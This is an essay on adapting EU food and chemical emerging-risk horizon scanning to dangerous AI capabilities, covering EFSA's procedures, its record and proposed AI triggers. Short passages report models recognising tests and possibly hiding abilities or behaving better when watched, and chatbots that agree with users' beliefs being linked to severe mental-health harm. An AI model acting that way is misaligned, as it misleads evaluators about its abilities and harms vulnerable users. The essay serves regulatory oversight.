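# Horizon scanning for dangerous AI capabilities: building it on the record of food and chemical emerging-risk systems

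## How food and chemical regulators look for new risks, and what changes with AI

Horizon scanning is the organised, repeated search for signals of future risks and changes. Governments do it in many fields. The OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* draws on 129 exercises from 2020 to 2025 on technology alone. European food and chemical regulators have practised versions of it for years, because their routine methods tend to detect new risks late. Inspectors test food for contaminants already on a list, and toxicologists assess substances that somebody has already asked about, so neither picks up a toxin that nobody is looking for.

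AI regulators have a similar problem with dangerous capabilities, meaning things an AI system can do that could cause serious harm if someone misused the system or if it acted against instructions. One example is finding exploitable flaws in software. Developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, and users sometimes find out first.

### Where the practice came from

The legal basis for the European food system is Article 34 of the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002), the law that also created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). Article 34 requires EFSA to search systematically for information that might reveal emerging risks. When EFSA suspects a serious one, it must ask the member states, the other EU agencies and the European Commission (the EU's executive) what they know, and they must reply "as a matter of urgency". EFSA then sends its evaluation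 to the Commission, the European Parliament and the member states.

Article 34 does not require anyone who receives the evaluation to do anything in response. Donohoe, Garnett and colleagues (2018) reviewed the procedure for EFSA in *Emerging risks identification on food and feed*. They attributed this gap to the lawmakers, who had not intended to set up a governance system with defined roles.

The lawmakers also left the term "emerging risk" undefined. EFSA's Scientific Committee defined it in July 2007, according to ISAAA's *EFSA Committee Adopts Definition of Emerging Risks* (2007), and *2025 EFSA Annual Report Emerging Risks and Horizon Scanning Activities* (Georgiev, Chobanov and colleagues, 2026) still uses that definition almost word for word. A risk is emerging if it comes from a newly identified hazard to which people may be significantly exposed, or from an unexpected increase in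 exposure or susceptibility to a known hazard. In a paper for its fifteenth scientific colloquium, EFSA distinguished this work from assessment during a crisis, which has its own procedures. Eight years after the law, Kocharov (2010) still called the field relatively new in a legal study, *EFSA and Identification of Emerging Risks*.

In parallel, the Dutch National Institute for Public Health and the Environment (RIVM) began a project in 2012, funded by three ministries, to build a system for spotting new or emerging chemical risks. RIVM's reason was that such risks keep appearing despite the legislation. Some come from new substances and new applications, others from substances in use for years whose effects nobody had recognised. Palmen and Kettelarij (2026), in *Methods for early identification of new and emerging risks of chemicals*, estimate that about 3,000 people die each year in the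 Netherlands from exposure to hazardous substances at work.

*Risk-First Approach*, an English summary from Stop Carcinogens at Work, contrasts "disease-first" detection, where doctors connect an illness to a job only after someone has fallen ill, with "risk-first" detection, where investigators identify the dangerous substance or type of work beforehand. The distinction carries over well to AI. A regulator that learns of an AI capability only after it has harmed people is using disease-first detection. The main risk-first instrument for AI is the capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do, including things its maker did not intend.

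### The terms

The 2002 law defines risk as a function of the probability and severity of an adverse health effect caused by a hazard. A hazard that nobody is exposed to, such as arsenic in a locked cupboard, is therefore not yet a risk. Georgiev and colleagues describe a case in which Finnish researchers measured inorganic arsenic, a known carcinogen, in rice-based drinks and found fairly low levels, up to about 30 micrograms per kilogram. The concern was for children who cannot drink milk and rely on rice products instead, because they take in much more arsenic than other people.

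Companies that make DNA to order use software to compare each order with known dangerous sequences. In its report on its 2026 horizon scan, the food regulator EFSA (2026) lists AI-designed proteins that evade this biosecurity screening as a signal "under analysis". EFSA asked member states whether anyone was working on the subject, found no activity, and planned to map the relevant experts and stakeholders in the second half of 2026.

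The table uses these cases and a few others. The AI entries for exposure, susceptibility and emerging risk are hypothetical.

| Term | Meaning | Food example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Something that can cause harm, such as a toxin or an AI capability | Inorganic arsenic, which rice readily accumulates | The ability to design a harmful protein that screening software misses |
| Exposure | How many people or systems a hazard can reach, and how much of it reaches them | How much rice drink children consume, and how much arsenic is in it | How many people can use a model with that ability, and how freely |
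| Susceptibility | How badly a given amount of the hazard harms those it reaches | A bird virus that usually causes mild illness in people can kill patients with weak immune systems | A DNA supplier that relies on software alone is easier to fool than one whose staff also vet customers |
| Signal | Information suggesting that a new or growing risk may exist, before anyone has established it | One fatal poisoning in North America from home-fermented corn | A press article reporting that AI-designed proteins could evade the software |
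| Emerging issue | A signal that assessors judge worth further investigation | Arsenic in rice drinks, on which EFSA's experts want more data | The same protein signal, once EFSA decided to map who could work on it |
| Emerging risk | A risk from a newly found hazard, or from new or increased exposure or susceptibility to a known one | Bongkrekic acid, the bacterial toxin behind the corn poisoning, in fermented foods | A developer publishes a protein-design model with this known ability for anyone to download |

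The second branch of the definition, which covers known hazards with unexpected or increased exposure, is easy to neglect and probably matters more than the first. All four topics that EFSA's expert networks classed as emerging risks in 2025 were of this kind. A search limited to new hazards would have missed all four. It would also miss an AI capability that experts have known about for a year and that suddenly becomes cheap or free.

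Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2455* (2025), a new law on chemicals data, an early warning signal can be based on uncertainty in the data, without proof of a risk, as long as that uncertainty could lead to the identification of a risk.

EFSA reserves the term "horizon scanning" for the earliest and faintest signals, which its *Emerging risks and horizon scanning* describes as not yet visible in current research or the media. It treats the search for nearer risks as a separate activity. The two have been drawing closer. According to the minutes of EFSA's *Thematic Join Session (TjS)* (2026), its scan now covers early emerging risks as well as long-term signals, trends and policy developments. For AI, the distinction hardly seems worth keeping, since what starts as a faint signal can be a released product within the year.

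### Who does the work

EFSA assesses risks but has no say in how they are managed. It relies heavily on two outside groups, whose members write up most of the topics that reach it. The Emerging Risks Exchange Network brings together experts from national food authorities, with observers from bodies such as the World Health Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration. The Stakeholder Discussion Group on Emerging Risks adds specialist knowledge from outside government. It dates from 2010, according to IFST's *Nominations to EFSA's Stakeholder Discussion Group on Emerging Risks*.

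The Rapid Alert System for Food and Feed (RASFF) is a network through which national authorities, the Commission and EFSA share news of dangers that someone has already found. A member that learns of a serious risk must immediately notify the Commission, which immediately tells the other members. The wider alert network that includes RASFF had 10,490 notifications in 2025, according to 3tres3's *EU report highlights food safety and animal welfare trends in 2025* (2026). In 2010, EFSA built tools to search RASFF messages for patterns, so past alerts can also serve as signals of new risks.

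For chemicals, the European Environment Agency (EEA) gathers data on pollution and exposure, and has until 2 January 2027 to set up an EU-wide early warning system. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) holds the data that companies file on their substances and will run an observatory for substances that need extra scrutiny. The Dutch National Institute for Public Health and the Environment (RIVM) works at national level, and its methods cover risks to workers, consumers and the environment.

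Three public bodies come closest to these roles for AI. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, also tests models and develops ways of measuring them. Their governments created both to test and advise. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act.

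### From signal to action

Whatever the field, a warning has to travel the same route before it protects anyone:

signal → triage → assessment → escalation → action

Cafodos, a fish preservative made of sodium citrate and hydrogen peroxide, is one example. It keeps fish looking fresh after it has begun to spoil, so dishonest sellers can use it to pass off fish high in histamine, which makes people ill. The signal was an outbreak some years ago that investigators linked to adulterated anchovies, together with new laboratory methods that may reveal more cases. Germany's federal consumer protection office raised the issue with the network of national experts.

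Triage means deciding how soon and how closely to examine each signal. EFSA's staff make a first selection, and the topics they judge relevant go to the networks, which work from a standard briefing note. PARC's *Early Warning System*, from an EU research partnership on chemical risks, describes a prototype that adds a useful check at this stage for whether existing laws and measures already cover the substance.

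Assessment establishes whether there is a risk and what kind. The networks classed Cafodos as a known hazard with unexpected or increased exposure. This assessment takes much less work than what EU food law calls risk assessment, which has four steps: identifying the hazard, characterising it (how much harm a given amount does), assessing the exposure, and combining the results into a statement of risk.

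Escalation passes the warning to people with the power and the duty to act on it. In this case the issue went to the EU Food Fraud Network. Georgiev and colleagues mention targeted inspections of high-risk seafood suppliers as a possible action, but do not report that any took place.

EU food law separates risk assessment from risk management, the weighing of policy options, to keep politics from influencing the science. As a result, the people who understand a warning best cannot act on it themselves and must hand it to risk managers. The risk managers' strongest power is also hard to use on a weak signal. Under Article 53 of the 2002 law, the Commission can suspend sales of a food across the EU, but only where it is "evident" that the food is likely to pose a serious risk that member states cannot contain, and an emerging risk is almost by definition not yet evident.

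### What differs with AI

The five links hold for AI. What happens inside them has to change, for reasons to do with the thing under scrutiny.

Food changes slowly enough for committees to review new risks at scheduled meetings. EFSA's national experts dealt with their 2025 topics at two meetings. When they could not tell whether tralopyril, a coating for salmon nets, was a food safety problem, they postponed the question until Norway had finished a study of 50 salmon samples. This was reasonable, since the coating will be much the same when the results come in. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, release new ones every few months, so a finding about one model may be out of date before a committee has met to discuss it. An AI scanning system therefore has to reassess risks when a new model is released or the price of an old one falls sharply, as well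 as at scheduled times. Its assessments also need expiry dates, which are mostly unnecessary for food opinions.

AI models are also harder for outsiders to test than food. Anyone with a laboratory can buy a carton of rice drink and test it, but the most capable AI models sit on their developers' computers, and outsiders see only what the developer allows, which may be nothing before release. Chemical regulators have a milder version of this problem. Under the recitals of the European Union's 2025 law, companies should give ECHA free samples on request when it needs them for a study. An AI regulator needs at least an equivalent right to test models, including those a company uses only internally, and to see the company's own test results. The difficulty of access is partly offset by the small number of developers, who are easier to watch than every farm and importer in Europe.

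That advantage disappears when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone can then run a copy and no one can recall it. Food law relies on traceability and recall to limit the damage from a late warning. A regulator has to test a model before the developer publishes its weights, because afterwards the regulator can only help potential victims prepare.

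Even a model that stays on its developer's computers can gain abilities after release without any retraining. When users connect it to a web browser, to programs that run code, or to other models, it can complete tasks that it failed on its own. New combinations occasionally create unexpected risks in food too. Investigators in Singapore traced mercury on produce from an indoor farm to vapour from the coating on its LED lights, a source that ordinary checks on vegetables would be unlikely to reveal. Because people routinely use AI in new combinations, testers have to assess the model together with its tools and continue assessing it after release.

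Tests are less trustworthy for AI because a model, unlike a contaminant such as arsenic, may respond to being tested. Some models have written in their working notes that the situation looked like a test, and a model that can recognize a test might hide an ability or behave better than it would in ordinary use. The closest parallel in food is fraud. Some fish is treated with Cafodos so that it passes visual checks, and scientists are responding with methods that detect the breakdown of proteins. In AI testing, a success should count for more than a failure. Carrying out a dangerous task shows that a model has the ability, but failing is weaker evidence that it doesn't, so one failed attempt should not be enough to close a signal. The scanning system also needs other sources, such as records of real use and incident reports.

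The hardest difference to design around is that AI capabilities have no dose-response curve, which toxicologists use to show how harm rises with the amount of a substance. In the arsenic case, researchers combined measured levels with national consumption figures to estimate the added lifetime risk of cancer. Finland now advises, as a precaution, against rice drinks as a main beverage for children under six. Regulators also use dose-response curves to set reference values, the exposure levels below which they expect no harm or only acceptable harm. Nobody has a unit of dose for an AI capability. Doubling a model's score on a hacking test does not double the damage it could do, and one skilled attacker may matter more than a million ordinary users.

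A scanning system for AI needs capability thresholds that the regulator sets in advance, with written reasons, and estimates given as ranges, in place of the curve. It also needs authority to act before the science is settled. Article 7 of the 2002 food law offers one model. It lets authorities take provisional measures when an assessment has identified possible harm but scientific uncertainty persists, as long as the measures are proportionate and are reviewed within a reasonable time. Food regulators can treat such cases as exceptions, but an AI regulator will probably face such uncertainty with most of the serious warnings it receives.

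## How well the food and chemical systems have performed

There is less evidence on how well the food and chemical systems work than two decades of practice might suggest. EFSA publishes yearly counts of the topics it examines, and one of its working groups reviewed the procedure in 2018. The European Environment Agency published a study of false alarms in 2013. None of these sources measures how much harm the systems have prevented.

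### EFSA's yearly results

*EFSA's activities on Emerging Risks in 2023* (Gkrintzali, Georgiev and colleagues, 2024) reported that EFSA and its networks discussed 32 potential issues in 2023 and concluded that five were emerging risks. The five ranged from alcohol replacement drinks to a nanomaterial for treating wastewater.

*EU networks identify seven emerging risks* (Food Safety News, 2025) reports that 65 issues were collected for 2024 and seven emerging risks were identified, including the spread of *Ostreopsis*, a toxic alga. EFSA characterised 38 of the 65 issues, which roughly means that someone wrote up the topic and the networks categorised it. In 2025, according to Georgiev and colleagues, EFSA considered 55 topics, analysed 43 in depth and characterised 25, of which four were emerging risks.

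| Year | Topics considered | Topics characterised | Emerging risks | Share of those considered | Share of those characterised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 32 | – | 5 | 16% | – |
| 2024 | 65 | 38 | 7 | 11% | 18% |
| 2025 | 55 | 25 | 4 | 7% | 16% |

The 16% and 7% shares are not comparable, because all 32 topics of 2023 had reached discussion, while the later totals include ideas that EFSA's staff set aside early. Measured against the characterised topics, the share hardly changes, but that is probably luck because the numbers are tiny. At their first meeting in 2025, the national experts found four emerging risks among the ten topics they judged, and at their second and last meeting that year they found none among nine.

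More importantly, these figures measure activity, and they can rise without food becoming safer. The share of emerging risks goes up if staff discard weak topics sooner, and the total goes up if a national authority has more time for writing.

The results depend heavily on who writes up the topics. Of the 25 topics characterised in 2025, Germany's federal consumer protection office wrote up eight and PHF Science, a New Zealand research institute, wrote up seven. Authorities in five other EU countries and one trade association wrote up the other ten. Twenty-one of the 27 member states wrote up none, though their experts could still comment on other people's topics. The German office and its Irish counterpart wrote up all four emerging risks. It seems unlikely that new food risks are so concentrated in the places that write up topics.

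Most topics end undecided, and 17 of the 25 (68%) finished 2025 as "further information needed". Among the national experts alone, 10 of 21 topics were undecided in 2023 and 13 of 19 in 2025. This status is often the right response to a weak signal, and it does no harm if somebody then collects the information. Sometimes that happens. EFSA's networks named trifluoroacetic acid, a breakdown product of the industrial chemicals known as PFAS, as an emerging risk in 2024, and the Commission has since asked EFSA to review the safe exposure level. Other topics stay undecided. In 2024 the networks wanted more information on whether people catch *Helicobacter pullorum*, a bacterium, from poultry products. A year later EFSA found no new evidence and left the status unchanged. Georgiev and colleagues give such updates for individual topics but don't count how many undecided topics from earlier years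 have been settled.

The last four topics (16%) ended as "not emerging", a label that mostly did not mean they were judged harmless. The networks closed only one, a study linking sugar to premature ageing in survivors of childhood cancer, because the evidence was weak. They closed a milk substitute made from fish because existing rules already cover it, and the northward spread of leishmaniasis, a disease carried by sand flies, because EFSA was studying it under another mandate. The fourth was a consumer trend that they did not consider a specific risk. EFSA's staff had also set aside a study of pesticide exposure in children living near vineyards because they considered it a matter for risk managers. If any of these later hurts people, EFSA's records will not show a mistake. An AI regulator should therefore record "we think this is harmless" and "this is someone else's job" as separate verdicts,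 so that it can check its own judgement.

### The 2018 review

EFSA's working group on emerging risks reviewed the procedure step by step, listing its strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats. Donohoe and colleagues concluded that the main strength was the expert networks, which gave EFSA access to specialists in every field it covers. They particularly praised the network of national experts, calling its members strong and committed.

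The weaknesses were in how EFSA handled topics after they arrived. It decided only whether each one counted as an emerging issue, then published a list with no consistent ranking, so readers could not tell the worrying issues from the merely interesting ones. An earlier version of the procedure had asked experts to estimate a probability for each criterion, but they found this too difficult, and EFSA never put it into practice.

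Donohoe and colleagues also judged the assessments to have "low reproducibility", meaning that a different group, or the same group on another day, might well reach a different verdict. They gave no measurements to support this, but it could be tested easily by giving the same briefing notes to two panels that do not confer and counting how often they agree. Until someone does that, it is hard to tell how much of the change in results from year to year comes from the risks and how much from the panel members.

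Nobody was responsible for following up. EFSA had identified many topics since it began, but it had no regular cycle for returning to them when new knowledge appeared. There was also no method for estimating how much harm or financial loss the work had avoided. This is difficult to estimate because it requires a credible account of what would have happened without the warning. If an authority acts and nobody falls ill, it may have prevented an outbreak, or there may have been no outbreak to prevent.

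Two well-known failures suggest that the weak point is interpreting and connecting early intelligence. In one, Sudan I, an industrial dye, turned up in spices. In the other, the horsemeat scandal, sellers passed off horse as beef. According to Donohoe and colleagues, early intelligence existed in both cases, but the authorities could not work out what it meant and did not connect the different sources. Collecting more signals would probably not have helped them much.

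In the eight years since the review, EFSA has addressed some of the problems it identified. In 2023 it enlarged its stakeholder group, which Donohoe and colleagues had found unrepresentative, from 19 to 26 member organisations, although the group still had no academic members. It has also built a platform to keep its emerging-risk work in one place, started a newsletter, and in 2025 screened nearly thirty outside reports and articles for longer-term signals. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that EFSA now has "a robust and adaptive system". They base this on the range of topics analysed, the methods and the partnerships, but do not estimate how much harm has been avoided.

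### How many warnings were false alarms

A scanning system can also fail by prompting action against a risk that does not exist. Critics of precaution often say this is common. The first volume of the EEA's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) contained only case histories in which warnings existed and nobody took preventive action. While preparing it, the editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable.

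Hansen and Tickner examined the matter properly in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the second volume in 2013. They drew on an earlier study, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), for which Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner had searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares" and interviewed experts. The search found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Most came from a handful of books and reports, the majority of which were critical of regulation.

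A case counted as a real false alarm only if a regulator had suspected a risk and taken measures against it, and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" (67% or more on a scale borrowed from climate science) that the risk was absent. For this evidence, Hansen and Tickner relied on international expert panels where these existed, then on national bodies, and on journal articles only where neither had reported. The counts below come from their list of all 88 cases.

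| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Alarm, but no regulation followed | 11 | The measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism |
| The claim looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Hair dyes and certain cancers |
| Reducing one risk would have raised another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Real false alarm | 4 | Mass vaccination against swine flu, 1976 |

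The other three real false alarms, also American, were a warning label on saccharin, officials' long reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a decision to plant extra maize in 1971 to guard against a crop disease that did not return on a large scale.

The swine flu case caused the most human harm of the four. After an outbreak among soldiers at one army base, the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population and reached 40 million people before stopping, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December 1976 the authorities had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths, and the disease was several times more common among the vaccinated. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the signal became clearer. The advisory committee never properly discussed this, apparently because its leading figures thought distribution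 would take too long.

Four of the 88 cases were false alarms, which is under 5%. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is "misplaced", but I would not rely on the percentage.

The list includes only cases that an author criticized, so it omits unnecessary regulations that no author criticized and the much larger number of warnings that nobody disputed. Four in 88 is therefore not the rate at which regulators raise false alarms, which can't be calculated from these cases. Some entries also overlap, since nuclear power is listed separately from the Three Mile Island reactor accident, and pesticides separately from DDT.

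The definition makes a false alarm very hard to confirm, because scientists rarely prove that something is harmless. Hansen and Tickner mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. If every case where "the jury is still out" eventually proved harmless, and regulators had acted in all of them, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 36, or 41% of the list. Among the cases with a clear verdict on the risk itself, 28 were real risks and 4, or one in eight, were false alarms.

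Another problem is that a case counted as "real" if there was a hazard and some exposure, however small the resulting risk. Acid rain counted because it had damaged certain sensitive mountain forests, even though the same American assessment found no known harm to most forests. Showing that a small risk exists does not answer many of the critics. ACSH's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, one of the main sources of cases, includes scares in which "a very small risk was exaggerated" or nobody had weighed the risk against the benefits.

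Leaving out alarms that led to no regulation also makes more sense in a study of regulators than in an evaluation of a scanning system. No government restricted the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine, yet vaccination rates in the United Kingdom fell after an alarm about its safety. A body that publishes warnings has to count that kind of harm, even when no law follows.

Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently, refer readers to a 2007 discussion by Cox, and set out their categories so that others can repeat the exercise. A sounder design would choose the warnings before knowing how anyone had judged them. Allan Mazur came closer in a book described in Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*. He took 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that Edward Lawless had already listed, and judged them a generation later, when the science on many had settled.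 Warnings that reached the press from scientists working conventionally at orthodox institutions proved true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen advocates. But this sample is also biased, since a warning had to become a controversy to be listed.

A narrower finding survives the criticism. At least 28 of the 88 entries on a list compiled by people looking for overreaction posed some real risk, including ozone depletion and lung cancer from second-hand smoke. Confident claims that an alarm was baseless have a poor record. AI regulators will hear such claims from companies whose products are under suspicion, and should ask for the evidence before closing a case.

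### How long the response takes

Recognising a risk is of little use if the response comes decades later. The *Late lessons* volumes contain many examples of this, but most of their histories concern warnings that people ignored, so averaging their delays would overstate the typical time between the first scientific warning and regulation. PreventionWeb, a United Nations website on disaster risk, counts only five stories in the second volume that show the benefit of a quick response.

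Measuring performance fairly requires a list of warnings fixed in advance and, for each, the dates of the first usable warning, official recognition of the risk, and the start of protection. The first date is the easiest to get wrong, because researchers who already know that a chemical is harmful can search backwards for the earliest hint, even though it may have looked no different at the time from many hints that came to nothing.

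The calculation also has to include warnings that nobody has yet acted on, because a study that looks only at regulated chemicals will make regulators seem faster than they are. Suppose that regulators answered five warnings after ten years each, and that five others are still waiting after thirty. The average delay for the answered warnings is ten years, but the average for all ten is at least twenty years and still growing.

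Corrections can also take years. Hansen and Tickner suggest that regulators can catch over-regulation quickly, and the swine flu response of 1976 is consistent with that. The first soldiers fell ill in late January, the president announced the vaccination programme on 24 March, and the programme was over by the end of the year. Food irradiation took much longer. American regulators withdrew permission for irradiated bacon in 1968 after studies found adverse effects in animals. The World Health Organization's review cleared the technology in 1981, and new American approvals began in 1983, fifteen years after the withdrawal. Swine flu was quicker to correct because a flu season ends and everyone can see whether the epidemic came, whereas showing that a food is safe takes years of experiments that somebody has to fund.

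Delays inside a scanning system are easier to measure, and EFSA's are long. The national experts met on 3 and 4 May 2023, and the annual report with their conclusions appeared nineteen months later, in December 2024. The report on 2025 came out in July 2026. Member states see briefing notes and minutes earlier, but Donohoe and colleagues found in 2018 that the annual report was not delivering information in time. A nineteen-month delay is tolerable for rare earth elements in food, but far too long for AI models that developers replace every few months.

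### The risks that nobody counts

To judge any warning system, one needs four numbers. The table sets out what the food and chemical record offers for each.

| | The risk was real | The risk was not real |
|---|---|---|
| **The system raised it** | Catches: EFSA counts the topics it flags, but not how many proved right | False alarms: four confirmed among 88 disputed cases, none of them from a scanning system like EFSA's |
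| **The system did not raise it** | Misses: no count, only famous examples | Correct silence: no count |

The most important figure is the detection rate, the share of real emerging risks that a system catches. EFSA's published figure is the share of examined topics that it flagged, rightly or wrongly. The two can differ widely. If two agencies each examined 25 topics and flagged four, all of them real risks, both would publish a share of 16%. But if five real risks were developing in the first agency's area and forty in the second's, the first would have caught 80% of them and the second 10%.

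Food and chemical systems do not count the risks they miss because there is no complete list of real risks to compare with, harm may take years to appear, and no office is assigned to look for its own oversights. Incidents such as Sudan I reveal a few misses, but only those large enough to make the news.

The record suggests that networks of experts can keep supplying plausible topics year after year, and that the difficulties tend to come later, in ranking the topics and following them up. It doesn't show what proportion of new risks these systems catch, or whether they catch them sooner than ordinary inspection and research would have. EFSA's design is therefore a reasonable one for an AI regulator to adopt, but nobody has shown that it works.

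AI regulators could get better evidence about their own misses, because testers can retest old models. When someone discovers a dangerous capability, testers can check which earlier models already had it. They can then measure the delay between such a model's release and the first warning, and count a capability that was present for a year without any warning as a miss. This works only if developers keep their old models, so the regulator's right to test should cover those too.

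## Deciding what to look for and who does the looking

Before collecting signals, a regulator has to decide which changes count as signals and which body will look for them. Mistakes in these decisions are hard to notice later, because a danger outside the definition or the body's remit may never be assessed.

### Three triggers for AI

EFSA's definition of an emerging risk depends more on whether a risk is changing than on how large it is. At the meeting recorded in EFSA's *Emerging Risks Exchange Network (EREN) Minutes of the 35th meeting* (2026), national experts concluded that hepatitis A in imported berries was "not an emerging risk", even though it causes repeated outbreaks, because the hazard is well known and countries with mandatory reporting had seen no increase in cases. They did class covert mortality nodavirus as an emerging risk. Scientists first found this virus in farmed aquatic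 animals, but cases in China have now linked it to eye disease in people, and nobody is sure how people catch it. Hepatitis A probably makes far more Europeans ill, but hygiene rules and inspections already cover it.

Each branch of the definition gives a trigger for AI.

| Trigger | Branch of EFSA's definition | What has changed | Where the first signs appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| New capability | Newly found hazard | A model does something dangerous that earlier models could not do, or could not do reliably | Capability evaluations, research papers |
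| Wider reach | New or increased exposure | A known capability gets cheaper, a developer publishes the weights, or companies build it into products | Prices, releases, product launches |
| More vulnerable target | New or increased susceptibility | A known capability meets people or systems that it harms more easily | Hospitals, banks, schools and the bodies that oversee them |

Gradual improvement fits this scheme badly. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks become three to eight times longer in a year, but no new capability appears in any single month. The regulator therefore has to set in advance the levels at which an improvement counts as new, because otherwise each step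 looks like more of the same and nobody opens a file.

The next table applies the triggers to five developments from 2025 and 2026. The UN panel reported the test-recognition and chatbot cases. The consumer finance case comes from the *Emerging Technology Horizon Scan 2026* (2026) by the FCA, the UK's financial regulator. The other two come from EFSA's own scans.

| Development | Trigger | Reason |
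|---|---|---|
| AI tools can design proteins that resemble known toxins and that screening software may miss | New capability | Researchers demonstrated it only recently |
| Leading models are getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading results | New capability | It weakens the tests that regulators use to find other capabilities |
| AI tools are becoming part of how consumers budget, save and make financial choices | Wider reach | The tools could already give advice, but more people now receive it |
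| Severe mental health incidents, including deaths, linked to chatbots that agree with whatever a user believes | More vulnerable target | Agreement that merely flatters most users can harm someone in a crisis |
| AI-generated science spreads false certainty | More vulnerable target | Agencies such as EFSA rely on outside papers and experts, so convincing fakes can distort their assessments |

Some cases fit more than one trigger. The chatbot case also fits the wider-reach trigger, since over a billion people now use conversational AI every week. Staff should record every trigger that applies, because the remedies differ. A developer can limit reach by restricting access, but protecting people in a crisis also requires help from doctors and families.

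Capability evaluations can find the protein and test-recognition cases but would probably miss the other three, which depend on who uses a model and for what. Regulators of finance, health and education hold much of that information, so an AI regulator that monitors only AI companies will see little of it.

### A fast search and a slow scan

EFSA runs two workflows. The fast one, emerging-risk identification, decides whether a specific topic is an emerging risk. At their June 2026 meeting, the national experts assessed seven new briefing notes and identified one emerging risk, the nodavirus. They also reviewed new evidence on eight older notes and decided that none needed a fresh analysis. This at least begins the regular follow-up that EFSA's reviewers found missing in 2018.

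In the slow workflow, which EFSA calls horizon scanning, staff check a signal against EFSA's current strategy, judge its relevance (including for EFSA's reputation), look for partners in the EU and elsewhere, work out which skills EFSA lacks, and consider whether the science is mature enough for regulators to use. An internal Preparedness Council then decides, and EFSA may update its strategy. EFSA set out these steps for its national contact points in February 2026.

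When EFSA invites others to submit signals, it asks for matters that its work programme and existing law do not cover, that would require new skills, or that could affect its duties. No step in the process measures the danger to the public. In 2025 the process handled both AI-designed proteins and employees' fear that technology will make them obsolete. EFSA closed the second topic after receiving no reports of anxiety from its staff.

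An AI regulator needs both the fast search and the slow scan, and because faint AI signals turn into products so quickly, it should put every signal through both. In the fast search, staff ask who could come to harm soon and who could prevent it. In the slow scan, they ask what knowledge, powers and staff the regulator will need in two or three years. Georgiev and colleagues list the protein signal only under horizon scanning, so EFSA's expert networks never judged whether it was a possible risk.

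The Netherlands and Sweden divide the work between organisations. According to the minutes of a joint session that EFSA held with its networks in June 2026, the Dutch food authority (NVWA) runs a slow scan that involves detecting signals, working through scenarios, and making staff aware of their own assumptions and biases. The results feed a "trend radar" for strategic planning. A separate expert platform, which two ministries set up in 2020 after the Dutch Safety Board had reported on emerging food risks, does the fast search. In 2025 it discussed 42 signals and passed six to the officials who decide (Razenberg, de Jonge and colleagues, 2026, *Signaleringsoverleg Voedselveiligheid*).

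Sweden's food agency (SLV) groups its experts into "nodes", each of which analyses signals in its own field. A central hub combines the results in an annual report for planning and preparedness. Chemical signals go to a Toxicological Council, whose members come from public authorities and universities. The council evaluates the signals and reports them to SamTox, a group that coordinates the responsible authorities (Kemikalieinspektionen, *Toxikologiska rådets årsrapport 2023*).

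Nodes would suit AI well, because few people who can judge a hacking signal can also judge a biological one. The hub would then have to look out for signals that fall between fields. There is no evidence yet on whether the Dutch or the Swedish arrangement catches more. NVWA reported difficulty embedding the work across a large organisation and keeping attention on the long term.

### How signals get lost between remits

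In 2025 EFSA assessed 14 signals in its slow scan and closed 12 of them, 11 because "actions" were in place and one because it saw no need for further action. Staff had set aside ten more topics after a preliminary look, mostly because existing rules covered them or another body was responsible for them. Weight-loss drugs, for example, are medicines and so outside EFSA's remit.

Bottex (2025), in *Horizon Scanning Updates*, defined a "concluded" signal as one that goes no further in the process, sometimes with specific actions still to carry out. The actions vary a great deal. For fish sludge as a source of phosphorus in animal feed, the safeguard was an existing legal ban, which is a good reason to stop. For carbon-offset schemes, whose tree planting can introduce invasive species, the safeguard was a discussion at a workshop. EFSA's *Horizon Scanning Report 1st Semester of 2026* (2026)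 also lists thawing permafrost, which may release old microbes and contaminants, among the signals concluded because of actions. EFSA noted "significant uncertainty and knowledge gaps" and flagged the matter to the European Environment Agency.

EFSA's decision in 2025 to stop work on contaminants from warfare looks premature. It stopped because accidental radioactive contamination comes under the Euratom Treaty, where EFSA has no active role unless asked, and because assessing the chemicals would be "work as usual". That same year, its expert networks examined two specific contaminants and found that existing systems covered them less well than those reasons suggest. One was chloropicrin, a widely banned farm fumigant that armed forces have reportedly used as a weapon in Ukraine. Routine import controls do not screen for it, and the experts questioned whether laboratories had a suitable method.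 The other was caesium-137, a radioactive substance found in shrimp at US ports after a smelter in Indonesia processed contaminated scrap metal. The experts wanted to know which systems monitor food for radioactivity when no nuclear accident has occurred. A quick comparison of the two workflows would have shown that the networks' findings conflicted with the reasons for stopping.

EFSA can often close a signal safely because EU law requires an assessment before a product goes on sale. The national experts dismissed a signal about new methods of removing mould toxins from food for this reason. Most AI models reach the market without such approval. An AI regulator that closes a signal because "existing rules cover it" should have to name the rule and the body that enforces it.

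### AI-designed proteins

The protein signal stayed open through 2025, while nearly all the others closed. It began with an October article in Singularity Hub, a technology news site. By early December, Bottex and Maggiore (2025), in *Horizon Scanning Report 2nd Semester of 2025*, had told EFSA's Advisory Forum that nobody had a method for judging what a protein might do when its sequence matches nothing in existing databases.

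EFSA normally assesses this kind of product by comparison with something familiar. A protein that has never existed in nature has no counterpart and no history of safe consumption. EFSA therefore found its guidance "not fully adequate" in three areas:
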